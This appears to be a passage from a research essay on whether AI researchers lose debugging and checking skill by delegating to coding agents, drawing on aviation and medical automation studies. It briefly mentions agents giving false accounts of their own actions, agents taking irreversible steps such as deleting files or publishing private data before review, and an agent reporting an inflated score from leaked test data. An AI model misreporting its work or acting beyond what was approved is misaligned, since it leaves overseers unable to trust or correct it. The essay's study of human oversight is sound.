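The experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. By a simple calculation, the true change could range from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, so a drop slightly smaller than the Polish one is still possible. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding growths under 5 millimetres. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect exists only while doctors are using AI on other patients and fades when they stop.

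The result for the inexperienced doctors doesn't rule out harm from AI. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. Their rate rose, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. They may already have been as good as they were going to get, or the AI may have slowed their learning. Either explanation is possible because the trial had no trainees who worked without AI throughout.

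In a longer study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years after it introduced AI, and also found no decline in their detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this robust evidence against deskilling but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

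The medical evidence for lasting skill loss is weak. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the studies do not establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts.

Office work provides a possible example of real forgetting. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues examined accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated accounting system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Few programmers have delegated whole tasks to AI agents for more than about two years, so a similar loss might not have appeared yet.

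### Engineers who learn with AI

The strongest evidence from programming is about acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39 percent, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, though these groups had only four and seven people. More than half of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, so general coding experience did not prevent the gap. The trial did not test whether people lose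 skills they already have, because the participants started with no knowledge of Trio and took the quiz in the same session.

According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. How people use AI seems to matter. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people built software with either unrestricted or more structured AI help. The two groups were equally productive, but when they later had to maintain software without AI, 77 percent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 percent of the structured group.

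### Checking the machine's work

Experiments in medicine show that people often fail to catch an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes studies in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians who had been trained to use AI. But people can also trust AI too little. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone.

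The evidence on programmers comes mostly from surveys. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, and by the second survey 82 percent said they spent less time writing code. One recalled doing "a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Others said that checking the AI's code took more and more of their time, so the answers don't show that engineers in general became less careful.

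In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they worked with AI, they read documentation less often and made less use of a debugger, a tool for stepping through code line by line. Engineers find faults through both activities and also learn how the system works. Skipping them may therefore cause an engineer to miss an existing error and be less able to find later ones.

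### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). The staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

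The usage records show that delegation increased. Between February and August 2025, the average length of the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The team that trains new models used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. These figures are more reliable than the survey answers, but they don't measure how carefully people checked the results.

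Some staff believed they were losing skill. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that the skills could come back if needed. Another said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading a lot of code unrelated to the bug, which taught people how the whole system worked, whereas Claude now takes them straight to the problem. Others were not worried, and one thought that testing ideas faster had helped them learn.

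Several engineers were more concerned about supervision. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that looked clever but was dangerous in a way only an experienced person would recognise. Some engineers occasionally did a task without Claude to maintain their skills, much as some pilots hand-fly for practice.

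Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills, and it didn't report how many people thought their own had declined. It acknowledges that the answers were not anonymous and that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Employees asked about their own company's product have a reason to be positive, which may make their admissions of lost skill more believable than their estimates of productivity. But people judge their own work poorly even without such a reason. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

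The study is also out of date, because agents can now do much longer tasks than in August 2025. Researchers probably get less hands-on practice now than these figures suggest.

In *Stack Underflow* (The New Atlantis, 2026), a software engineer with more than ten years' experience describes trying a coding test without AI and giving up. The engineer could still explain the solution but could not write it. A retest could measure this kind of loss, but this is one person's account of an informal attempt, with no earlier score on the same test.

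### How to test AI researchers

The missing study could follow the design of the Munich comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots. An AI laboratory would choose researchers at random, instead of asking for volunteers, and group them by how recently they had built or debugged an experiment without AI. It could measure this from the records of their coding tools, as the pilot study used landings in the past 30 days. Each group would include junior and senior people, so that the laboratory could separate the effect of recent practice from that of total experience.

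Everyone would then work on the same faulty experiment without AI. It might seem to show that cleaner training text improves arithmetic, when the text actually contained some of the test questions. No error message would appear, as with the altimeter failure in Casner's simulator. The researchers would record whether each person distrusted the result, whether they found the cause, whether they blamed parts that were working, and how long they took.

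The study would need about 60 people in each group, for a total close to the 126 pilots in Munich. That would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if, for example, 70 percent of the people with recent practice found the fault and 45 percent of the others did.

A second task could test monitoring. Participants would receive another faulty experiment, along with an agent's false report that everything had worked, and decide whether to accept the result. Someone who found the fault in the first task but accepted the false report in the second probably had the skill and did not use it. To tell whether people had lost a skill or never acquired it, the researchers would need evidence of what those people could do before they had agents, such as old hiring tests. Without it, they could at least compare people who ran experiments by hand for years with people who have always had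 agents.

The biggest weakness would be that researchers, unlike long-haul pilots, largely choose how much they practice, and those who are bad at debugging may delegate more of it to AI. A better version would randomly assign some researchers to work without AI one day a week, then test everyone again after six months.

Recruiting participants could be difficult. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more developers were declining to join its productivity trial because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who depend most on AI stay away, the study will underestimate any loss. Participants may also cheat. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings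 to check that people complied.

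## Which lessons hold for AI researchers and which do not

Until someone tests AI researchers directly, applying the pilots' results to them means arguing by analogy. Many people made this analogy in 2025 and 2026, most of them software engineers writing about their own trade, and they disagree about how well it fits.

### Who makes the comparison

Some see almost no difference between aviation and software. *Children of the Magenta Line* (Schwab, 2026) argues that AI-assisted software development is "repeating the pattern at speed". The title is an aviation nickname for pilots who follow the coloured route on the navigation display instead of flying the aircraft.

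In *A Lesson from the Cockpit*, Allamaraju (2026) matches three crashes with three dangers for programmers. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilots tried to lower the nose while the autopilot was raising it, because they didn't understand what the system was doing. Near Cali in 1995, the crew put a Boeing 757 on course for a mountain, which Allamaraju calls "cognitive surrender". Allamaraju uses the third crash, Air France 447, as an example of skill atrophy.

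Skill loss is a poor explanation for the Air France 447 crash, because neither co-pilot had practised a high-altitude stall in a jet, so they had little skill to lose. A laboratory that drew its lessons from this crash would worry less about keeping old skills fresh and more about what it had never taught. Koenig (2026) used the same crash and Asiana 214 in a talk urging programmers to maintain their fundamentals, but the Asiana crew's trouble also came partly from inadequate training and a false belief about the autothrottle.

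The more academic versions rely on Bainbridge or on simulators instead of crashes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* finds that most of Bainbridge's paper still applies. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) calls aviation "a relevant parallel" and presents simulators as the industry's remedy.

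Critics of the comparison object that it pictures a person sitting back. *AI is a Race Car, Not Autopilot* (Southgate, 2026) compares AI coding to a race car, which is fast with any driver but more likely to end badly with the wrong one. If that is right, the programmer is still driving and gets plenty of practice. In a forum discussion, *Why AI metaphors can mislead product teams?*, one contributor says that "autopilot" suggests a calm cruise, while most agents sometimes do very well and sometimes fail without anyone noticing at first. That sounds like the kind of machine that worried Wiener and Curry most, which works well enough that people trust it but still fails in ways that catch them out.

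Writers also disagree about whether the two jobs are alike. In *747s and Coding Agents*, a developer at an AI laboratory recalls a Boeing 747 pilot telling him that after a while in the job "there's no improvement", and feels the same about supervising coding agents. In *The 747 Problem*, Midas Tools replies that the analogy is backwards, because the pilot is locked into his job and the developer is not.

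Some of this disagreement is about different ways of working. A programmer who accepts or rejects suggestions line by line still controls the work directly. A researcher who describes an experiment in a paragraph and later reads a report is much more like a pilot watching the flight management computer, and by late 2026 researchers often do their engineering that way.

### A test for each lesson

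A lesson about pilots' skill is worth applying to AI researchers if three conditions hold:

- The person will still have to do the work, or judge it.
- The ability fades with disuse.
- Practice can restore it at a bearable cost.

The first condition rules out skills nobody needs any more. The second rules out knowledge that lasts without practice, such as the basic principles of flight, which Lubold's pilots remembered after up to two years away. It also rules out skills a person never had, which require teaching instead of refresher practice.

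There is some reason for optimism about the third condition. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes lost skill as the most straightforward to correct of the harms it considers, at least in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. How long that takes is less clear. *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) suggests that recovery takes a couple of weeks after a long absence, and that an absence of a year or two requires formal retraining, but this is one writer's rule of thumb.

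The main drawback of unaided practice is lost output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) analyses a firm that can keep a worker engaged in a task the AI does better. This lowers output now but builds the worker's skill, which the firm will need when the AI fails. As agents improve, each hour of unaided work means more lost output, so the same practice will be harder for a laboratory to justify each year.

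### Thinking skills and recent practice

Pilots' cognitive skill seems to fade faster than their hand-eye skill, and research engineering is almost all cognitive. There is evidence of the same pattern beyond aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster in cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than in physical ones.

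But "cognitive" covers very different abilities. Mengelkoch's trainees mainly forgot sequences of steps, and Lubold's pilots forgot which page of the computer held the information they wanted. A researcher might similarly forget the command that starts a training run but remember that a model can memorise its training data. Friedrichsen, who now codes only occasionally, says he looks up many things he once knew by heart, although his experience still helps.

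Remembering commands doesn't meet the first condition, because an agent or a manual can supply them. Working out why an experiment has gone wrong does meet it, but nobody has measured how fast diagnostic skill fades in researchers or pilots. Practising diagnosis is a reasonable precaution, though the aviation evidence doesn't show how often to do it.

Recent practice was also a better predictor of how well pilots flew than total experience. By analogy, a senior researcher who last debugged an experiment two years ago may be less able to take over from an agent than a junior one who did it last week. However, Ebbatson and the Munich researchers measured how steadily pilots held a speed or a path by hand, the kind of skill research engineering uses least, and neither tested fault diagnosis.

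Seniority may matter more in research than in flying, because long experience teaches people which results are too good to be true. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction. Expertise therefore still helps people direct an agent, but the study doesn't show whether experts would catch the agent's mistakes, or whether expertise unused for years would help as much.

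At least one profession whose work is mostly mental has a rule requiring recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. For a researcher, a similar minimum would be between four and five hours of unaided work a week. The rule reflects the regulator's judgment and doesn't prove that the amount is right, but it suggests how much time a serious requirement might take.

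### Measuring skill instead of asking about it

Gillen's pilots overrated their raw-data flying, and the programmers in Becker's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. *The Skill Atrophy Trap* (2026) argues that people who feel faster while getting slower have no internal signal that something is wrong. The lesson that performance has to be measured, because people misjudge their own, holds for AI researchers even if they turn out to have lost no skill.

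Engineers could misjudge their own skills in either direction, though. Becker's trial measured speed with AI, which is different from ability without it. An engineer who says his skills are atrophying may only have noticed that working by hand feels slow compared with using an agent. Laboratories have as much reason to check reports of lost skill as reports that skills are intact.

A simple way to check is to plant known errors in some experiments and ask people to say which ones are flawed. Counting the errors they catch is not enough, because someone who rejects everything will catch them all. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory:

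d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of flawed experiments that the person rejects, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones rejected, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 50 percent of the flawed experiments and 5 percent of the sound ones scores 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.6. A second reviewer who rejects 70 percent of the flawed experiments and 30 percent of the sound ones scores 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.0. The second reviewer catches more flawed experiments but is worse at telling them from sound ones.

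With 100 flawed and 100 sound experiments, the first reviewer's score would have a standard error of about 0.25. A test of that size could distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one, but it could easily miss a slight decline in one reviewer's skill over a few months. It also tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### Watching, drills and incentives

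Casner and his colleagues suspected that watching a computer preserves skill only in people who follow along, but their evidence was weak. Programmers disagree about how much they learn from reading code or watching an agent. The developer in *747s and Coding Agents* thinks that reviewing code "surely teaches you less" than producing it. One reader answered that he reads hundreds of lines for every line he writes, and another said he learns a lot by watching an agent solve problems outside his own field.

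Both sides could be right if the benefit depends on how hard the person thinks. Researchers have an advantage because they can stop to read the code, ask the agent why it made a choice, or try to predict the result. But people often take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

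One suggested remedy is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. A researcher could write down the result they expect from an experiment, and what would make a result suspicious, before opening the agent's report. This takes a few minutes, so it easily meets the condition on how much time a remedy can take. Whether it preserves skill is untested.

The lesson about drills applies better to AI research. Varied, unpredictable practice prepared pilots better than predictable drills did, and AI laboratories can provide it more cheaply than airlines can. A researcher can copy an old experiment, introduce a fault and give it to a colleague, who spends an afternoon looking for the fault. Gan and Gan suggest planting a leak between training and test data, an unsuitable statistical test or a sign error. The faults need to vary, and some of the experiments should have none,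 or people will learn to check only for leaked test data.

Friedrichsen argues that as agents improve, the problems left for people will increasingly be strange ones that nobody expected. That strengthens Bainbridge's case for teaching general methods, such as changing one thing at a time or first reproducing a result known to be right.

Performance measures could discourage practice in research even more than in flying. Some pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear showing up in the airline's data. A researcher who spends every Friday debugging by hand will finish fewer experiments than a colleague who doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

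Even without the target, however, practice would take researchers extra time. A hand-flown approach takes about as long as an automatic one, but writing an experiment by hand can take days when an agent needs an hour. The FAA's advice roughly amounts to permission to practise. That is unlikely to be enough for researchers, so the laboratory would have to set aside time for practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long people spend on each review to detect when they have stopped paying attention, but warn that managers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Airlines' experience with flight data suggests taking that warning seriously, because a reviewer who knows that managers are monitoring review times can leave a page open without reading it.

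### Time to stop and think

A researcher who distrusts an experiment can usually halt it, save the records and return to the problem later. The pilots of Air France 447 could not stop the aircraft to think, and the continuous stall warning began less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

This makes several aviation findings less worrying for research, including those about startle and slowness. The extra minutes that some of Lubold's pilots needed to prepare the cockpit would hardly matter in an experiment that runs overnight. A rusty researcher who still gets the right answer by the end of the day may be good enough.

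A laboratory that can stop work also needs less skill in reserve. In an example from Gan and Gan, an automated checking system fails, people lose 10 percent of their checking ability each period, and new training first helps in the fourth period after the failure. If work has to continue, the staff must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the ability they need, so that they still have enough just before the training takes effect. A laboratory that can suspend the work until the checker is fixed or people are ready may need no reserve.

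Researchers also have more room to be suspicious than pilots do, because a false alarm in research often leads only to a rerun, whereas a pilot who wrongly rejects an airspeed reading may create a new problem. In one case in Gan and Gan's model, people whose skill had declined caught 21.5 percent of errors when they wrongly rejected 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent when they wrongly rejected 20 percent.

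Friedrichsen accepts that office work rarely requires people to act within seconds, but points out that employers want them to check AI output about as fast as the AI produces it. A researcher with a deadline might not stop an experiment that looks fine. An agent might also do something that can't be undone, such as deleting files or publishing private data, before anyone looks. Being able to pause the agent helps only if someone does so before it acts.

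### Replacing the agent

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots have to fly because nothing else on board can do it for long. A researcher whose coding agent gets stuck can start another one, perhaps from a different company. Researchers may therefore have to take over less often than pilots do, which weakens the case for staying able to write all their code by hand.

The second agent is not always an independent check. If the first agent builds a faulty data file and the second uses it, they can agree on a wrong answer. A good automatic check may also leave people less able to cope without it. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that weighs the cost of maintaining human skill against the harm from missed errors. The table compares the weakest and best of their three automated checkers.

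| Errors, in the model | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Missed on average over a long period | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice, because people's skill adds so little while the checker is working. These results come from a model with assumed costs and rates of decay, so the exact percentages mean little. But the model shows how an organisation could let skill decline without being careless, and still miss fewer errors overall. The organisation would be worse off, though, if errors missed during a checker failure were much more harmful, or if the checker tended to fail when the work contained more errors.

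### Many agents and a changing job

Flying an airliner has changed slowly enough for regulators to write licences and standards for it. A raw-data approach, for example, has a known path and a permitted error of one dot on the deviation scale. There is no agreed standard for debugging a training run, and one written today might be out of date in two years. A drill for a particular software library could preserve a skill that nobody needs, which is another reason to practise general methods.

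US law requires pilots to stay proficient, but it requires very little hand-flying. The contrast that one reader of *747s and Coding Agents* drew between pilots and software engineers, who have no legal duty to stay proficient, is therefore smaller than it sounds.

A bigger difference is the number of machines each person supervises. Two pilots supervise one airliner, while one researcher may supervise many agents. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, describes how Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, runs five copies of it at once and moves between them. According to Friedrichsen, an agent's plan is often more than 50 or 100 lines long, sometimes several hundred, and can have a serious mistake deep inside it.

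If a researcher's agents finish 40 experiments a day and a careful check takes two hours, she can check only four in an eight-hour day. If she picks them at random, she has a 10 percent chance of checking any particular flawed experiment, however skilled she is. Better debugging would help her less than knowing which four to check, or having automatic tests that narrow the choice. The pilot studies offer little evidence about how to choose what to check, because a pilot has only one aircraft to watch.

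A researcher who runs many agents could not take over by hand if they failed, since no one person could do their combined work. What aviation has learned about monitoring and diagnosis is therefore more useful to her than what it has learned about manual control. An agent can also give a false account of its own actions, as OpenAI reported in October 2026.

### A false reading in two settings

A pilot is climbing to an assigned altitude at 1,500 feet a minute, and the altimeter has begun to lag behind the true height. When the aircraft reaches the assigned altitude, the altimeter still reads low. If the pilot trusts it and keeps climbing, the aircraft will be 300 feet too high 12 seconds later.

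Suppose a researcher wants to know whether cleaner training text makes a model better at arithmetic. A model trained on the old text correctly answers 60 percent of the 1,000 test questions. An agent prepares the cleaner text, partly from a website that happens to contain 200 of the test questions with their answers. The new model gets 95 percent of those 200 right but still only 60 percent of the other 800. Its overall score is (0.95 × 200 + 0.60 × 800) / 1,000, or 67 percent. The agent reports a gain of seven points, although the model is no better at arithmetic.

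| | Lagging altimeter | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Days or weeks, until someone relies on the result |
| Independent check | Other altimeters, already in the cockpit | A search for leaked questions, or a new test, which someone has to request |
| Reason to doubt the reading | It conflicts with other instruments | None, unless the gain seems implausible |
| Skill needed | Comparing instruments and deciding quickly which to believe | Imagining how a good score could be wrong |

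The researcher has far more time than Casner's pilots, but fewer signs that something is wrong. The pilots all noticed the faulty altimeter, so their main difficulty was acting on their doubts in time. The researcher might never have doubts, because the score went up as she had hoped and she sees no evidence against it. An ordinary test of statistical significance wouldn't help either, because a gain of seven points on 1,000 questions is more than three standard errors.

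According to *Lessons from Aviation* (2026), a short blog post, pilots learn early to be sceptical of "what the machine says" and to compare it with other sources, including the view out of the window. The researcher has to create her own second source. She could ask an agent to search the training text for the test questions, then score the leaked and unleaked questions separately, which would show that the gain came entirely from the 200 leaked ones. She could also test the model on new questions of the same difficulty.

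An agent could do any of this in minutes, so she doesn't need to write the search herself. But she does need to know that test questions can leak into training text, and to suspect a leak when the results are good. A second agent might suspect one for her if she gave it the original files and asked it to find faults, but probably not if she gave it only the first agent's summary.

### Skills worth letting go

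Aviation has given up many skills on purpose. *Flight Deck to Desktop*, from the Open University Business School, describes a British VC10 of the early jet age leaving Heathrow with a captain, a first officer, a flight engineer and a navigator. Navigators on ocean flights used a sextant to find their position from the stars. Within about two decades, computers and better instruments replaced most of the navigator's and engineer's work, and airliners now fly with two pilots who never learn that skill.

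None of Casner's pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon, and they did it badly. That matters only if they might have to do it. An airline could reasonably accept the loss of this skill where aircraft have more than one navigation computer and controllers can direct a lost crew by radar. Flying has become much safer since pilots began to lose such skills.

Evidence on older tools outside aviation is also somewhat reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculator use improved students' mathematical skills. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more technology. The paper suggests that generative AI could have different effects because it takes over composing answers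 as well as storing information and calculating, but it treats this as an unproven hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt.

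A reader of Newport's essay asked whether Python programmers have lost a skill because they no longer write assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Another reader replied that handing work to an agent means outsourcing all of one's thinking. The more important difference is reliability. A compiler, which translates code for the processor, follows fixed rules and is so rarely wrong that few programmers inspect its output. An agent has to interpret a vague request and can misunderstand it. If agents or automatic checks become as dependable as compilers, many more skills will fail the first condition, and laboratories can stop practising them.

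Until then, it helps to separate the skills researchers need to judge an experiment from those they need only to produce one. The division below is rough.

| Mainly for production | Mainly for judgment |
|---|---|
| Remembering commands and the details of software libraries | Knowing what a healthy training run looks like |
| Writing routine code to load data or draw charts | Reading code well enough to see what it measures |
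| Starting and scheduling runs | Choosing a fair comparison |
| Converting code from one framework to another | Designing a test that could prove the result wrong |

Anthropic's usage data fit this division fairly well. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and the agent decided most of how to do it. People in every major occupation usually got their coding tasks done, so skill at writing code no longer seems essential for getting working code, though working code can still produce a misleading experiment.

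The hardest question is whether people keep their judgment once they stop doing the hands-on work that taught it to them. Osmani argues in *Skill Atrophy* that evaluating code takes stronger skills than writing it, and that nobody can spot a flawed design without having designed a system. Heiss (2026) asks how learners can build the expertise to work with AI output if AI does their exercises, and what happens to experienced researchers who mostly review. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support to the worry about learners.

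Gan and Gan think that people can keep a checking skill without keeping every task through which they learned it, because simulations or designed exercises might replace the routine work. They add that this has to be assessed task by task. Their view seems most plausible for experienced researchers, who have already seen many experiments fail and may need only regular practice at diagnosis. Newcomers have seen fewer failures. Running some experiments by hand would teach them what ordinary mistakes look like, even if they never need to write that code again.
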